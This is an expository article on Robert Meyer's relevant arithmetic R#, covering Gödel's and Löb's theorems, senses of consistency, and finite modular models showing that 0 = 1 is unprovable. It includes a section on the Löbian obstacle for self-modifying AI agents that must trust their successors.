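# The relevant arithmetic R#, its finitary proof of absolute consistency, and its fitness as the logic of a self-trusting agent

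## Why a consistent arithmetic cannot vouch for itself

R# (read "R sharp") is a formal system of arithmetic that the logician Robert K. Meyer built in the 1970s. It has the usual axioms for the natural numbers, but in its logic a contradiction does not imply every sentence. R# is of interest because of a limit on ordinary arithmetic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of axioms containing elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In 1955 Martin Löb proved the stronger result that such a system proves "if A is provable, then A" only for sentences A that it already proves. In 2013 two artificial intelligence researchers encountered this limit while trying to describe a machine that could trust a successor it designed.

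### Peano arithmetic and its proofs

The ordinary system is first-order Peano arithmetic (PA). Its vocabulary consists of the numeral 0, a stroke for the successor, or next number (so 0′ is 1 and 0′′ is 2), plus, times, equals, variables for numbers, and the logical words "not", "and", "or", "if", "for all" and "there is". Two axioms state that 0 is not the successor of any number and that different numbers have different successors. Four more give the rules for addition and multiplication: x + 0 = x, x + y′ = (x + y)′, x × 0 = 0, and x × y′ = (x × y) + x. The rest are induction axioms, one for each formula A(x), which state that if A(0) holds, and A(x′) holds whenever A(x) does, then A(x) holds for every x.

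The equation 1 + 1 = 2 becomes 0′ + 0′ = 0′′ in this notation. To prove it, the second rule for addition turns 0′ + 0′ into (0′ + 0)′, and the first turns 0′ + 0 into 0′, which gives 0′′. Proving a general law usually requires induction. For example, 0 + x = x holds for 0 by the first rule, and if it holds for x, then 0 + x′ = (0 + x)′ = x′, so it also holds for x′.

A formal proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line either is an axiom (of arithmetic or of logic) or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The main rule, modus ponens, lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". In PA, "if A then B" is the material implication A ⊃ B, which is only an abbreviation for "not-A or B". Checking a formal proof doesn't require understanding it, and a short computer program can do it.

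Checking a proof is mechanical, so arithmetic can describe it. Each symbol is assigned a number, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". The formula 0 = 0 then gets the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and the exponents in the factorization of 90 give back the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, and lists get codes in the same way. Gödel showed that PA has a formula that holds of two numbers exactly when the first codes a proof of the formula coded by the second. Using this formula, "there is a number that codes a proof of A" can be expressed as an arithmetical sentence, written □A.

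If A has a proof, PA can verify the code of that proof by calculation, and so PA proves □A. Calculation is not enough to prove not-□A when A has no proof, because such a proof would have to rule out every number at once as the code of a proof of A.

### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

Gödel's method for producing self-reference, the diagonal lemma, yields a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to not-□G. Suppose PA proves G. Then it proves □G, by the calculation just described, and it also proves not-□G, which is equivalent to G. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. This is the first half of the first incompleteness theorem. The second half is that PA does not prove not-G either, under the somewhat stronger assumption that it never proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on while also proving that some number fails A.

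The second theorem comes from formalizing the proof of the first inside the system. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* stresses that the first half of that proof needs only reasoning about strings and computations, not infinite ordinals or the axiom of choice. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if 0 = 1 is not provable, then G is not provable". Since "G is not provable" is equivalent to G, a proof in PA of not-□(0 = 1) would give a proof of G, which is impossible if PA is consistent.

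Löb's theorem grew out of a question by Leon Henkin, who asked about a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Is it provable? The theorem states that if PA proves □A ⊃ A, then PA proves A, and Henkin's sentence is provable as a special case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb drew up three conditions on □ to replace a more complicated set that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had used in 1939:

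- **Necessitation.** If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- **Distribution.** PA proves □(A ⊃ B) ⊃ (□A ⊃ □B).
- **Internal necessitation.** PA proves □A ⊃ □□A.

The proof also needs a self-referential sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L ⊃ A. The diagonal lemma again supplies it. In English, L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then A". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) counts the existence of L as a fourth condition, since the theorem doesn't apply to a language that can't express self-reference. Given line 1, every line below is a theorem of PA.

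1. □A ⊃ A. This is the assumption.
2. L is equivalent to □L ⊃ A. This is the choice of L.
3. L ⊃ (□L ⊃ A), from 2.
4. □(L ⊃ (□L ⊃ A)), from 3 by necessitation.
5. □L ⊃ □(□L ⊃ A), from 4 by distribution.
6. □(□L ⊃ A) ⊃ (□□L ⊃ □A), by distribution.
7. □L ⊃ (□□L ⊃ □A), from 5 and 6.
8. □L ⊃ □□L, by internal necessitation.
9. □L ⊃ □A, from 7 and 8.
10. □L ⊃ A, from 9 and 1.
11. L, from 10 and 2.
12. □L, from 11 by necessitation.
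13. A, from 10 and 12 by modus ponens.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is 0 = 1, as Arbital's *Löb's theorem* shows. If PA proved not-□(0 = 1), it would also prove "not-□(0 = 1), or 0 = 1", which is the same formula as □(0 = 1) ⊃ 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent.

The schema "if □A then A", for every sentence A, is called reflection. Someone who trusts PA believes every instance of it, but PA proves only the instances where A is already a theorem.

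### Hilbert's programme and the cost of a contradiction

These theorems mattered so much in the 1930s because of a plan Hilbert had proposed in 1921. As Zach (2005) describes it in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, the plan was to cast classical mathematics in systems of axioms, then prove those systems consistent by "finitary" means alone. A finitary proof uses only concrete, checkable operations on finite objects such as strings of symbols. Nobody doubted this kind of reasoning, and Hilbert hoped to use it to justify reasoning about the infinite, which some mathematicians distrusted.

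For PA the whole task comes down to one formula. It is enough to show that 0 = 1 is unprovable, because in classical logic any contradiction leads there. Suppose a system proves both A and not-A, and let B be any sentence at all:

1. A, and therefore "A or B".
2. Not-A.
3. B, from lines 1 and 2, because line 2 rules out the first alternative.

Logicians call this explosion. If B is 0 = 1, any contradiction in PA, however remote from counting, yields a proof that 0 = 1.

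Hilbert's method works well on a small scale. The teaching handout *Finitism and incompleteness* proves the consistency of a system that deals only with whole sentences and connectives like "not" and "if". Every axiom has the value 1 (true) however one assigns 1 and 0 to its parts. Modus ponens, which infers B from A and "if A then B", preserves that value, because "if A then B" has the value 0 when A has 1 and B has 0. Every line of every proof therefore has the value 1. The negation of "if A then A" always has the value 0, so it cannot be proved. The reasoning refers only to finite strings and a table with two values.

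This method does not work for PA. PA's first two axioms together require infinitely many distinct numbers, so under the classical reading of "not" no finite table can make all the axioms true. *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (Zach 2026) reconstructs Hilbert's own approach, which was to remove unbounded quantifiers from formal proofs by substitution until nothing in the proof referred to an infinite totality. Zach adds that the infinite later returned in the consistency proof itself. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in 1936, but he used induction along an infinite ordering called ε₀, and PA cannot prove that induction along so long an ordering is valid.

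The usual verdict on the programme also assumes that PA can formalise finitary reasoning, which appears to be a modest part of what PA can express. If it can, a finitary proof that 0 = 1 is unprovable would translate into a proof in PA of not-□(0 = 1), which the second theorem rules out. In 1931 Gödel left open the possibility that some finitary arguments could not be expressed in his formal system. The philosopher Michael Detlefsen raised a different objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Kurt Gödel*, he doubted that a formula must satisfy the third condition on □ to express provability. These are minority positions, and the theorem itself is not in dispute for PA with its standard provability formula.

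In *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, written in the 1970s but published decades later, Meyer (2021) attributed the problem to explosion. He thought that no puzzle about coded self-reference should cast doubt on elementary facts such as 5 + 3 = 8. In PA such a puzzle does, because a proof of Gödel's sentence G would lead within a few lines to 5 + 3 = 9. Meyer considered this a defect of the logic, not the arithmetic, and claimed that a better logic repeals the second theorem, or at least the significance people attach to it.

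He also complained that "not" in PA does not behave like the English word. PA proves □A whenever A is a theorem, but if PA is consistent, it never proves not-□A, even when A is not a theorem. By explosion, PA proves 0 = 1 ⊃ A for every A, so by necessitation and distribution it proves □(0 = 1) ⊃ □A. A proof in PA that some formula is unprovable would therefore also prove PA's consistency, which PA cannot do if it is consistent.

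The suspect step in the short argument for explosion above is line 3, which infers B from "A or B" and "not-A". Since A ⊃ B means "not-A or B", this is the same rule as modus ponens for ⊃, so rejecting the step means giving up modus ponens for ⊃ as well. Löb's proof uses that rule, either directly or to chain implications together, in about half of its thirteen lines. Anyone who drops the rule needs another kind of implication to reason with, and whether Löb's argument can be rebuilt with it depends on that implication's logical properties.

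### An agent that builds its successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff brought Löb's theorem into the study of artificial agents with *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They considered an agent that takes only actions it can prove to be good, and that may build a successor which works the same way. "Tiling" refers to the repeating pattern in which each agent approves a successor that closely resembles it.

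*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a compact version. Its agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it does not fully trust. The component may suggest another action, but only with a formal proof, in some theory T, that the action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the default. An outside observer who believes T's theorems can see that the design never does worse, in expectation, than the default.

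Now let the suggested action be the installation of a successor with the same design, which checks proofs in a theory T′. The agent has to repeat the observer's argument, this time within T:

1. The successor will either take its default action or take one that T′ proves to be at least as good. The agent can establish this by inspecting the successor's code.
2. If T′ proves that an action is at least as good, then it is at least as good.
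3. So the successor will do at least as well as its default.

Step 2 is reflection for T′. The agent cannot replace it by checking the successor's proofs one at a time, because the successor will only find those proofs later, in situations the agent has not met. The successor may also be a much better mathematician than the agent. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes the general problem of making an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable even though those versions may far surpass it.

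Löb's theorem rules out the natural choice of letting T′ be T, so that the agent hands on its own standards of proof. If T proved the instances of reflection that step 2 needs, it would also prove outright that every action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst policy available. If those instances included the one for 0 = 1, T would prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. An ordinary theory like PA, or the standard set theory ZFC, lacks the needed instances, so an agent that uses one as T cannot approve even an exact copy of itself.

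One repair uses a sequence of theories in which T₀ is ZFC and each Tₙ₊₁ adds reflection for Tₙ. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, and so on down to T₀, so only seven rewrites are possible. Fallenstein and Soares found this unsatisfying. They had more hope for an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each has reflection for the next, though only for statements of a restricted form, such as the claim that, for all t, "at no time up to t does the AI destroy the world".

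They also warned against too much trust. An agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button at some time might reason that waiting is fine, because tomorrow it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. If it reasons this way every day, nobody ever presses the button. An agent with full reflection for its own theory can turn this "procrastination paradox" into a formal proof. An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot, so it presses the button.

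Part of the field has since moved away from proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that Löb's theorem seriously hampered the proof-based approach, and sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility instead. Work on the proof-based approach continues, however. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes that self-modifying programs should have to supply a proof with each modification.

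All of this assumes classical logic, in which an agent that proves one contradiction can prove that every action is best. An arithmetic that tolerates contradictions, as R# does, might serve the agent better. Participants in the forum thread *Tiling Agents* tried a similar idea with another contradiction-tolerant logic, but one of them conceded that the agent would need an extra condition before acting on a proof. Without it, the agent would be willing to take actions that it could also prove would not achieve its goal.

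## Seven things "consistent" can mean

In PA one contradiction yields a proof of everything, so it hardly matters which kind of breakdown the word "consistent" rules out. In R# it matters a great deal. Meyer listed seven things that someone might mean by calling an arithmetic consistent, in what looks like increasing order of strictness:

1. Some formula is unprovable. This excludes only a system that proves everything. Logicians call it absolute consistency, or Post consistency.
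2. 0 = 1 is unprovable.
3. No false numerical equation is provable. This excludes 2 + 2 = 5 and 27 × 37 = 998.
4. No incorrect polynomial equation is provable. An equation with variables is correct if it holds for all numbers, so this excludes (x + y)(x + y) = xx + xy + yy, which is short by one xy.
5. 0 ≠ 0 is unprovable.
6. No formula is provable together with its negation. This is negation consistency, and it excludes a system that proves both 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 ≠ 4.
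7. Every theorem is true.

Meyer used the equations in (3) and (4) as examples in *Kurt Gödel and the Consistency of R##* (1996), a later paper on a stronger relative of R#.

Sense (7) is stricter than the rest even in classical logic. If PA is consistent, it does not prove its Gödel sentence G, so adding the negation of G as an axiom produces a system that is free of contradiction and meets (1) to (6). But G is equivalent to its own unprovability in PA, so G is true and the new axiom is false. Meyer set (7) aside. Anyone who already believes that PA's axioms are true can immediately conclude that PA is consistent in this sense, and no mechanical test can identify the arithmetical truths for anyone who doesn't.

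### Why PA cannot tell the first six apart

For PA, senses (1) to (6) are equivalent. Five steps lead from (6) down to (1), and a sixth leads back up.

- **(6) implies (5).** PA proves 0 = 0, so a proof of 0 ≠ 0 would give it a formula together with its negation.
- **(5) implies (4).** Suppose PA proves an incorrect polynomial equation. Some choice of numbers makes the equation false. In the example above, x = y = 1 gives 4 = 3. PA proves that instance too, and subtracting the smaller side from the larger leaves k = 0 for some positive k. But k is a successor, so PA also proves k ≠ 0. Replacing k by its equal, 0, gives 0 ≠ 0.
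- **(4) implies (3).** A numerical equation is a polynomial equation with no variables in it.
- **(3) implies (2).** 0 = 1 is a false numerical equation.
- **(2) implies (1).** 0 = 1 is a formula.
- **(1) implies (6).** If PA proved both A and not-A, explosion would give a proof of every formula, and none would be unprovable.

Only the last step uses explosion. Meyer thought Hilbert went wrong here by assuming that there was a single test of reliability and that it could take any of these forms. Hilbert could not have seen the difference between the forms using classical logic.

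### Which steps survive in R#

R# adds to PA's vocabulary a second implication, →, from the relevant logic R of Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap. A → B requires a connection between A and B, and modus ponens is a rule for → but not for PA's implication, ⊃. Meyer's axioms in *Relevant Arithmetic* (1976) use → for "if", as in x = y → x′ = y′. By the induction rule, A(x) follows from A(0) and A(x) → A(x′).

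R# itself is consistent in senses (1) to (4), by an argument from finite models. So the useful question is whether consistency in one sense guarantees consistency in another for every theory that adds axioms to R# and keeps its rules.

All five downward steps remain valid in R#. They need calculation, subtraction and the replacement of equals by equals, and R# can do each of these with →. Of the steps back up, two remain valid and three do not.

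The step from (3) to (4) survives because a proof of an incorrect polynomial equation still gives a proof of any false instance. The step from (5) to (6) takes a little more work. R# proves 0 = 0 → (A → A) for every formula A. The logic R allows the order of premises to change, which gives A → (0 = 0 → A). It also allows contraposition, which turns the part in brackets into not-A → 0 ≠ 0. The result is

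A → (not-A → 0 ≠ 0).

If a theory proves both A and not-A, two uses of modus ponens for → now give 0 ≠ 0. So if the theory does not prove 0 ≠ 0, it does not prove any contradiction.

The step from (1) to (2) does not hold in R#, though it nearly does. Meyer showed that in R# 0 = 1 implies every formula that contains no negation, so a theory with 0 = 1 as a theorem would be useless for calculation, but it need not prove every formula. *Inconsistent Models for Relevant Arithmetics* (Meyer and Mortensen 2021, reprinted from 1984) gives a ten-valued truth table on which every theorem of R counts as true. If the table is applied to a domain with a single number and every equation gets the value t, the axioms of R# count as true, and so does 0 = 1, but 0 ≠ 1 → 0 = 1 gets the lowest value and counts as false. That last formula is the equivalent in R# of PA's 0 = 1, since Meyer proved that it implies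 every formula of R#.

The step from (2) to (3) fails in arithmetic modulo 2, where 0 and 2 are the same number, so 0 = 2 is true but 0 = 1 is not. Meyer and Mortensen show that all the theorems of R# hold in this arithmetic, given a suitable three-valued logic. Meyer liked this example because in PA the false equation 0 = 2 materially implies 0 = 1, and he saw no reason to suppose that someone who identified 0 with 2 had thereby identified 0 with 1.

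That leaves the step from (4) to (5), and so the whole gap between correct equations and freedom from contradiction.

### A theory with correct sums and many contradictions

Arithmetic modulo 2 works like a clock with two numbers, and Meyer and Mortensen use clocks of any size. On a clock with i numbers, an equation holds if its two sides leave the same remainder on division by i. In the three-valued logic, such an equation is both true and false, so its negation holds as well. An equation whose sides leave different remainders is false only, and its negation is true only.

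The set of sentences that hold on every clock with two or more numbers includes all the theorems of R# and is closed under R#'s rules. It contains no false numerical equation, because a false equation m = n fails on any clock with more numbers than the difference between m and n. For example, 0 = 6 holds on the clocks with two, three and six numbers but fails on the one with seven. So the theory meets (3), and with it (4).

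It fails (5) and (6). Every negated equation holds on every clock, including 0 ≠ 0, so the theory contains both 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 ≠ 4. It also contains the statement that 0 is the successor of some number, because 0 follows the last number on each clock. But it contains none of the equations 0 = 1, 0 = 2, 0 = 3 and so on that would identify that number.

Meyer and Mortensen hoped that inconsistent models might help settle open problems, and they tried them on Fermat's Last Theorem, then unproved. A model in which the theorem's negation did not hold would have shown the theorem to be true. The attempt failed because both the theorem and its negation hold on these clocks.

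### Are correct equations enough?

Meyer would not have recommended this theory, but he did argue that (6) was the wrong thing to worry about. He wrote that people want a formal system to be reliable, meaning fit for its purpose, and that consistency is interesting only as a guide to reliability.

Meyer argues that elementary arithmetic comes before logic, since people can do sums before anyone gives them axioms. He also holds that negation belongs to logic, because excluded middle, the law that either A or not-A holds, is not a fact about numbers. He concludes that anyone who adds logic to arithmetic must guarantee that the logic leaves the sums intact, which (1) to (4) do, but need not prove by arithmetic that negation never produces a contradiction. No one would expect to show by adding numbers that he avoids the liar paradox (the sentence that asserts its own falsehood). English may contain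 that contradiction, but its speakers isolate it and carry on. Meyer credited Belnap with the thought that it is only "a flea bite in the pursuit of knowledge".

In *Meyer's Relevant Arithmetic*, their introduction to the journal issue that published Meyer's typescripts, Ferguson and Priest (2021) call his position risky but admire how carefully he argued for it.

The premise that arithmetic comes before logic is convincing for sums. But the counting that teaches a child that 5 + 3 is 8 also teaches that it isn't 9. If knowledge of the first fact comes before logic, it's hard to see why knowledge of the second doesn't.

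This is a problem for the premise about negation, because one of Peano's axioms, that 0 is not the successor of any number, is surely about numbers. Meyer called it the only negative axiom and thought it suspicious, but he kept it, and he granted that mathematicians may say "not" when they express an intuition about numbers. He said that someone still had to separate the mathematical uses of "not" from the logical ones. R# needs the axiom to prove 2 + 2 ≠ 5, and it proves every correct statement of that kind. Meyer could not show by finitary means that R# never proves an incorrect one, such as 2 + 2 ≠ 4.

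Senses (1) to (4) don't rule out every false statement, even among statements without negation. Meyer could have avoided negation by writing 2 + 2 < 5 instead of 2 + 2 ≠ 5. In R#, this inequality abbreviates "for some z, 2 + 2 + z′ = 5". But the clock theory proves 0 < 0, which means only that 0 is the successor of some number. The guarantee covers equations, but it doesn't extend to everything that Meyer's distinction would count as arithmetic rather than logic.

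The inference that equations are what is worth guaranteeing is weaker still, because little of number theory consists of polynomial equations. The irrationality of the square root of 2 can be stated as x′ × x′ ≠ 2 × (y × y) for all x and y. Fermat's Last Theorem is also a claim that certain equations have no solutions in positive integers, and the infinity of primes is the claim that for every number there is a larger prime. Consistency in senses (1) to (4) guarantees nothing about any of these.

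If a theory that contains R# is consistent in sense (6), its theorems of the form "for all x, A(x)" have no counterexamples, provided A(x) is built from equations with "not", "and" and "or", so that calculation can check each case. If some number n were a counterexample to such a theorem, R# would prove not-A(n), because it proves every correct statement of this sort about particular numbers. The theory would also prove A(n), as an instance of its theorem, and a negation-consistent theory can't prove both. The statement about the square root of 2 is of this form, so without (6), a proof of it does not rule out a counterexample.

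A contradiction in R# would also spread further than Belnap's remark suggests. In R# every equation x = y implies 0 = 0, because symmetry and transitivity turn x = y into x = x, and subtracting x from both sides leaves 0 = 0. By contraposition, 0 ≠ 0 implies x ≠ y for any x and y. Since any contradiction yields 0 ≠ 0, a single one would make every negated equation a theorem. R# would then prove that no number is greater than 1, because "x is greater than 1" means that 1 + z′ = x for some z. A prime must be greater than 1, so R# would also prove that there are no primes, though it would still not prove 2 + 2 = 5.

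Meyer had an answer of sorts, which drew on Hilbert's distinction between mathematical statements that have a definite content and "ideal" ones, which serve only as a means of reaching statements of the first kind. Meyer suggested that negation is an ideal element in this sense, something people reason through on the way to positive facts, and he wondered whether there are any negative facts. A referee of the 1996 paper saw a tension between his demand for reliable systems and his claim that the "not" of formal arithmetic doesn't mean "not". Meyer called this a good point but repeated both claims, adding that with relevant logic some kinds of mistake "just can't happen".

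He was right about that, and it's a real gain over PA. But someone who proves that an equation has no solutions usually wants that result for its own sake, rather than as a step toward a positive fact. That person still needs the guarantee in (6), and it is harder to determine whether R# has it than whether R# proves 0 = 1.

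## The finite models that keep 0 = 1 unprovable

A model with two numbers and three truth values is enough to show that R# does not prove 0 = 1. The method, which also works for simple systems of "not" and "if", is to find a property that every axiom has and every rule preserves, then check that 0 = 1 lacks it. Meyer announced the proof in a short abstract in 1976 and concluded that Hilbert should have used R#.

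The two numbers are 0 and 1, with arithmetic modulo 2, which replaces each number with its remainder on division by 2. So 1 + 1 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1. The successor of 0 is 1, and the successor of 1 is 0. This contradicts Peano's axiom that 0 is not a successor, so the structure can't be a model of PA, meaning an interpretation that makes all of PA's theorems true. It can still be a model of R#, because the logic R allows a third truth value.

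### Three truth values

The logic RM3 has the values T (true only), B (both true and false) and F (false only). T is the highest and F the lowest, and both T and B count as true. "Not" exchanges T and F and leaves B unchanged. "And" gives the lower of two values, and "or" gives the higher. Since B is a truth value, this section uses A, C and D for formulas.

| A | C | not-A | A and C | A or C | A → C |
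|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | F | T | T | T |
| T | B | F | B | T | F |
| T | F | F | F | T | F |
| B | T | B | B | T | T |
| B | B | B | B | B | B |
| B | F | B | F | B | F |
| F | T | T | F | T | T |
| F | B | T | F | B | T |
| F | F | T | F | F | T |

The columns for "not", "and" and "or" come from Jan Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic. In *Alien Intruders in Relevant Arithmetic*, Meyer and Mortensen (2021) point out that the arrow differs from his in only three places: B → B is B instead of T, and T → B and B → F are both F instead of the middle value.

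In the last column, A → C counts as true exactly when the value of C is at least as high as the value of A. Modus ponens for → therefore preserves truth. If A and A → C both count as true, then C's value is at least as high as A's, so C counts as true too. R's other rule, which infers "A and C" from A and C separately, also preserves truth, because "A and C" takes the lower of two values that both count as true.

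Explosion is not safe. If A has the value B and C has the value F, then "A and not-A" has the value B, and "if A and not-A, then C" has the value F.

### The axioms of the logic

The logician John Slaney gives ten axioms for the connectives of R in *A Fresh Look at Relevant Number Theory*. Each is an implication, so we must show that its left side never has a higher value than its right. Three facts from the table help: F → C is always T; B → C has the same value as C; and T → C is T if C is T, and F otherwise.

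- **A → A.** The two sides are the same.
- **A → ((A → C) → C).** If A is F, there is nothing to check. If A is B, the right side has the value of C → C, which is at least B. If A is T, the right side is T → T when C is T and F → C when it isn't, and both are T.
- **(A → C) → ((D → A) → (D → C)).** If D is F, the right side is T → T, which is T. If D is B, the right side has the value of A → C, the same as the left. If D is T and A is T, both sides have the value of T → C. If D is T and A is not, then D → A is F and the right side is T.
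- **(A → (A → C)) → (A → C).** If A is F, the right side is T. Otherwise the two sides have the same value.
- **(A → not-C) → (C → not-A).** "Not" turns the order of the values upside down, so the two sides have the same value.
- **not-not-A → A.** Two negations restore the original value.
- **(A and C) → A, and (A and C) → C.** The lower of two values is no higher than either.
- **((A → C) and (A → D)) → (A → (C and D)).** "C and D" has the value of C or the value of D, so the right side has the value of one of the implications on the left.
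- **(A and (C or D)) → ((A and C) or D).** If D is at least as high as C, the left side has the value of "A and D", which is no higher than D. If D is lower than C, the left side has the value of "A and C".

Because the domain contains only 0 and 1, "for all x, A(x)", written ∀xA(x), means the same as "A(0) and A(1)", so it takes the lower of those two values. "For some x, A(x)" takes the higher.

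The axiom ∀xA(x) → A(t) holds because the term t must name either 0 or 1. The axiom ∀x(A(x) → C(x)) → (∀xA(x) → ∀xC(x)) also holds. Let d be the number at which C has its lowest value. Then ∀xC(x) has the value of C(d), and ∀xA(x) has at most the value of A(d). Lowering the value of an implication's left side never lowers the value of the implication, so the value of ∀xA(x) → ∀xC(x) is at least that of A(d) → C(d), which is at least that of ∀x(A(x) → C(x)).

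The other quantifier axioms combine two universal statements into one, or move a quantifier past a formula that doesn't contain its variable. In each, the two sides have the same value. R# also includes ∀xA whenever A is an axiom, and the value of ∀xA is then the lower of two values that both count as true.

### Peano's axioms modulo 2

An equation gets the value B if its two sides are the same number modulo 2, and F if they are not. So 0 = 0 is B and 0 = 1 is F. No equation gets T, but other formulas can, such as 0 ≠ 1.

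**Equality.** x = x is always B. The axiom x = y → (x = z → y = z) is T if x and y are different numbers. If they are the same, x = z and y = z have the same value, so the part in brackets is at least B.

The successor axioms x = y → x′ = y′ and x′ = y′ → x = y hold because successor swaps 0 and 1, so two numbers are equal exactly when their successors are.

Peano's four equations for addition and multiplication hold for ordinary numbers. They also hold modulo 2, because equal numbers have equal remainders and remainders add and multiply as the numbers do. Each equation therefore gets the value B.

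**0 is not a successor.** The axiom is 0 ≠ x′ for every x. When x is 0, the equation 0 = x′ becomes 0 = 1, which is F, so its negation is T. When x is 1, the equation becomes 0 = 0, which is B, so its negation is also B. The axiom takes the lower of these two values, B, and counts as true. Its negation, the statement that 0 is the successor of some number, is also B and counts as true.

In this arithmetic 1′ and 0 are two names for one number, so 0 = 1′ must have the same value as 0 = 0. If that value were T, then 0 ≠ 1′ would be F, and the axiom that 0 is not a successor would fail. True equations therefore get B instead. But then 0 ≠ 0 also counts as true, so the model can't rule out a contradiction.

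**Induction.** The rule infers A(x) from A(0) and A(x) → A(x′). If both premises count as true, with any other variables in A held fixed, then putting 0 for x in the second premise shows that the value of A(1) is at least as high as that of A(0), so A(1) also counts as true. The model's only numbers are 0 and 1, so A(x) counts as true for every x.

Some versions of R# replace the induction rule with an axiom, (A(0) and ∀x(A(x) → A(x′))) → ∀xA(x). If ∀x(A(x) → A(x′)) is F, the whole axiom is T. If it counts as true, then A(1) is at least as high as A(0), and A(0) is at least as high as A(1), because 1′ is 0. So A(0), A(1) and ∀xA(x) all have the same value. The left side can't be higher than A(0), so it can't be higher than ∀xA(x), and the axiom counts as true.

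Every axiom of R# therefore has the value T or B, and no rule leads from such formulas to one with the value F, so every line of every proof has the value T or B. The equation 0 = 1 has the value F, so R# does not prove it and is consistent in senses (1) and (2).

### Larger moduli and false equations

The same proof works on a clock with n numbers, for any n greater than 1. The successor of n − 1 is 0, and different numbers still have different successors. The axiom that 0 is not a successor is T at every number except n − 1, where it is B. If A(x) → A(x′) counts as true for every x, the value of A(x) never falls as x goes from 0 to n − 1, so induction holds too.

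A false equation is unprovable if some modulus does not divide the difference between its two sides. Any modulus larger than the difference works, but a smaller one is often enough.

- **2 + 2 = 5** fails modulo 2, because 4 is even and 5 is odd.
- **27 × 37 = 998** also fails modulo 2. The product of two odd numbers is odd (it's 999).
- **2 + 2 = 6** holds modulo 2, since both sides are even. It fails modulo 3, where 4 leaves the remainder 1 and 6 leaves 0.

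No single modulus refutes every false equation, since 0 = n is false for every positive n but holds modulo n. A small modulus is often enough, though. For example, 0 = 2520 holds modulo every number from 1 to 10 but fails modulo 11.

This gives consistency in sense (3), and therefore in sense (4), since a proof of an incorrect equation with variables would yield a proof of a false instance. Sometimes we must find the false instance before choosing the modulus. For example, 2 × x = 2 × y holds for all x and y modulo 2, where both sides are 0, but its instance with x = 0 and y = 1 is 0 = 2, which fails modulo 3.

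If "incorrect" means failing for some numbers, an incorrect equation has a false instance by definition. Meyer preferred the mechanical test of multiplying out both sides, collecting terms and checking whether the results are identical. He left it to the reader to show that two polynomials that differ in this way must differ at some numbers. With one variable, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d numbers, so they differ at one or more of the numbers from 0 to d. With more variables, each side is a polynomial in x whose coefficients are polynomials in the other variables, and some coefficient differs between the two sides. By the same argument with one variable fewer, that coefficient still differs for some values of the other variables. Fixing those values leaves two different polynomials in x alone, which differ at some number by the one-variable case.

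### When one equation implies another

The models also determine which false equations imply which others. Slaney states that, for particular numbers a, b, c and d, R# proves a = b → c = d exactly when |a − b| divides |c − d|.

Suppose first that the difference |c − d| is q times |a − b|. Call |a − b| k. R# proves that adding the same number to both sides of an equation gives an equivalent equation, and that multiplying both sides by the same number gives an equation that follows from it. So:

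1. a = b implies k = 0, by subtracting the smaller of a and b from both sides.
2. k = 0 implies k × q = 0, by multiplying both sides by q.
3. k × q = 0 implies c = d, by adding the smaller of c and d to both sides.

(R# also allows the sides of an equation to change places, so it doesn't matter which number is larger.)

Now suppose that k does not divide |c − d|. Then k can't be 1, because 1 divides everything. If k is greater than 1, then modulo k, a = b is B and c = d is F, so the implication is F and isn't a theorem. If k is 0, then a = b is true and c = d is false, because 0 divides only 0. In that case, the implication is F in any modulus where c = d is F.

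The equation 4 = 10 implies 1 = 13, because the difference 6 divides the difference 12, but it does not imply 1 = 4, because 6 does not divide 3. Similarly, 0 = 1 → 0 = 2 is a theorem of R#, but its converse, 0 = 2 → 0 = 1, is not.

Deriving 1 = 0 from k = 0 would require cancelling a factor, and R# has no general cancellation law for →. Modulo 2, for example, 2 × 0 = 2 × 1 is B but 0 = 1 is F. Meyer thought R# was right not to have such a law. In his view, two products are equal because their factors are, so an implication should lead from the factors to the products. R# does prove 0 = 2 ⊃ 0 = 1, because it proves 0 ≠ 2. Meyer regarded this as a fact about numbers, not a law for deriving one equation from another. The distinction is coherent, but mathematicians usually think of cancelling a common factor as applying a law too.

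Multiplication also depends on the logic's contraction axiom, (A → (A → C)) → (A → C). R# proves x = y → x × z = y × z by induction on z. The step from z to z′ uses the premise x = y twice, once to get x × z = y × z and once for the extra x or y that the step adds. Contraction allows this double use. According to Slaney, arithmetic based on relevant logics without contraction proves a = b → c = d only when the difference between a and b equals the difference between c and d, so in those systems 0 = 1 does not imply 0 = 2.

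R# can't prove the negation of 0 = 2 → 0 = 1 either. Modulo 3, both equations are F, so the implication is T and its negation is F. Meyer and Mortensen conclude that R# is incomplete, meaning it leaves some sentence neither provable nor refutable. Gödel's first theorem gives the same conclusion for consistent systems whose theorems a computer can list. The argument from finite models needs neither condition and takes two lines. However, the undecided sentence contains →, so it isn't a sentence of PA, and the result doesn't show which facts of ordinary number theory R# misses. Meyer and Mortensen thought the unprovable negation "feels true".

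### Why Hilbert could have accepted the proof

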